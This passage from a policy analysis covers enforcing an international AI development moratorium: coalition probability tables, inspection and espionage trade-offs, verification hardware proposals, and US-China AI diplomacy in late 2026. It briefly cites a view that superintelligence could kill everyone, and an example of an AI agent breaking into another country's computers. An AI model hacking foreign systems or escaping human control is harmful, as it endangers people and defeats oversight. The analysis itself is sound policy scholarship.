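| Near-universal | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 | 65 per cent |

The first row is too favourable to the United States, since no other state would enforce a purely American pause. China's membership makes by far the largest difference, but only because the example assumes that joining reduces its chance of trying to cheat from 0.9 to 0.2. If China joined the near-universal coalition and that chance stayed at 0.9, the last figure would fall from 65 to 35 per cent. A coalition led by China without the United States would have the same weakness, and far more of the world's chips would be outside it.

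### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows where better enforcement would help.

| Situation | Change | Chance that nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| China outside, all others obey | None | 19 per cent |
| China outside, all others obey | Nobody can detect anything | 10 per cent |
| China outside, all others obey | Response works half the time | 55 per cent |
| China outside, all others obey | China's chance of trying falls to 0.5 | 55 per cent |
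| Near-universal membership | None | 65 per cent |
| Near-universal membership | Nobody can detect anything | 38 per cent |
| Near-universal membership | Perfect detection of all seven states | 84 per cent |
| Near-universal membership | Great powers' chance of trying falls to 0.1 | 73 per cent |

Detection adds little against a state that stays outside the coalition and hides nothing. Going from no knowledge of China's programme to perfect knowledge improves the odds of enforcement by only nine percentage points, because other states can do so little with what they learn. Among members, the same improvement adds 46 points. Better ways of finding hidden sites therefore help much more after the great powers have joined than before.

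The formula probably understates the value of detection among members, because a government that expects others to catch it is less likely to cheat. It also treats each state's decision as independent, although a government that discovered a rival's secret project might start one of its own.

The odds also fall the longer the moratorium lasts, and Scher and colleagues think it may have to last for decades. If the 65 per cent figure applied to each decade, the chance of lasting three decades would be about 27 per cent. Better algorithms would probably lower it further by letting more states and private groups try to break the moratorium, unless the restrictions on research held.

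### Why a state might refuse inspections

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that prove compliance also reveal military weaknesses. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies their argument to AI. The problem is worst when permitted and prohibited work take place in the same building and satellites cannot tell them apart.

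Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biological laboratories. A silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

AI data centres fall somewhere between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers and a military agency on the same day. To check that a training run stayed below the limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and what they were doing. A rival could use the answers to work out how quickly the state could gather its computing power in a crisis, and how its best laboratory trains models. The rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI.

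Daley fears that these concerns reinforce each other. A government that worries about spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in other countries can then use the doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which makes the spying problem worse.

Similarly, in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate rather than a scientific calculation. The negotiations for a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

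### The prize for cheating

Even perfect, harmless inspections would not help if a state expected to gain more from winning the race than from stopping it. Daley's proposal assumes that neither side thinks a small lead would become permanent. A government that believed its lead would bring lasting dominance would have no reason to accept monitoring, although the government in second place might welcome it.

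Scher and colleagues reply that there is no prize, because superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, including its makers. Leaders who came to believe this would have little reason to cheat, which would lower a in the calculation above. That input matters at least as much as any monitoring. But they admit that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to stop. Leaders could also come to believe that superintelligence is dangerous in a rival's hands while still trusting their own developers to control it, which would make them more eager to race.

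States may also hesitate to join early, because early members give up useful AI, harm their own industry, risk leaking secrets and may drive developers and investors abroad. The rule against non-members owning AI chips partly addresses this, since a country that stayed out to attract developers would have little hardware to offer them. The rule works only if the coalition controls the supply of chips, so it would put much more pressure on the Gulf states than on China.

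### Whether inspectors can check without spying

One reply to Coe and Vaynman is that engineers can design equipment to confirm that a data centre is obeying the rules without revealing much else. The fullest assessment is a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states cannot reliably verify rules on data centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

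Under the scheme, states would install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres. They would also build a data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted, where computers could check sensitive records without showing them to anyone.

The finding is fairly robust because Harack and colleagues pessimistically assumed that developers could train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that militaries and intelligence agencies would use the chips the agreement covered. But the method does not address hidden sites. Aaron Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, so it is not a fully independent check on his proposal.

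An agreement signed soon would have to work without this equipment. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips until the equipment is ready. Coe and Vaynman expect states to resist this kind of access most, so the early years of a moratorium might be the hardest to negotiate.

Governments could start with less demanding measures. Daley suggests that the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting their size. This would provide warning and let both countries test the equipment. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and confidence.

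There is a precedent for testing verification methods before a treaty exists. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley warns that AI is moving too fast for this work to take that long.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has endorsed a moratorium. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown, cooperation with China and continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), President Trump played down the idea of intervening and said "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson criticised "fearmongering" and "vicious competition" but did not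 directly address a slowdown.

Trump's remark suggests that he sees AI as too great a prize to accept limits on it. Chinese officials have a different complaint. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's access to computing power. A coalition that relies on withholding chips from outsiders has to persuade China that joining would end the restrictions.

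Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The White House said its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not imply concern about systems far beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry described both talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

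The channel would be for emergencies such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree to. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

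On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But he said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said Xi had called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control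 (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

During the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The day after the meeting, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new position for Trump, but says he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would begin. Nothing announced so far limits training compute or requires either country to register its chips or admit inspectors.

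Trump also said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, although he recognised that China would then make its own. Bessent says Chinese companies have placed few orders even for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence. If China becomes less interested in American chips, access to them will give it less reason to join a moratorium.

Some American politicians want to go much further. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their countries' trade truce expires a few weeks later, on 10 January 2027.
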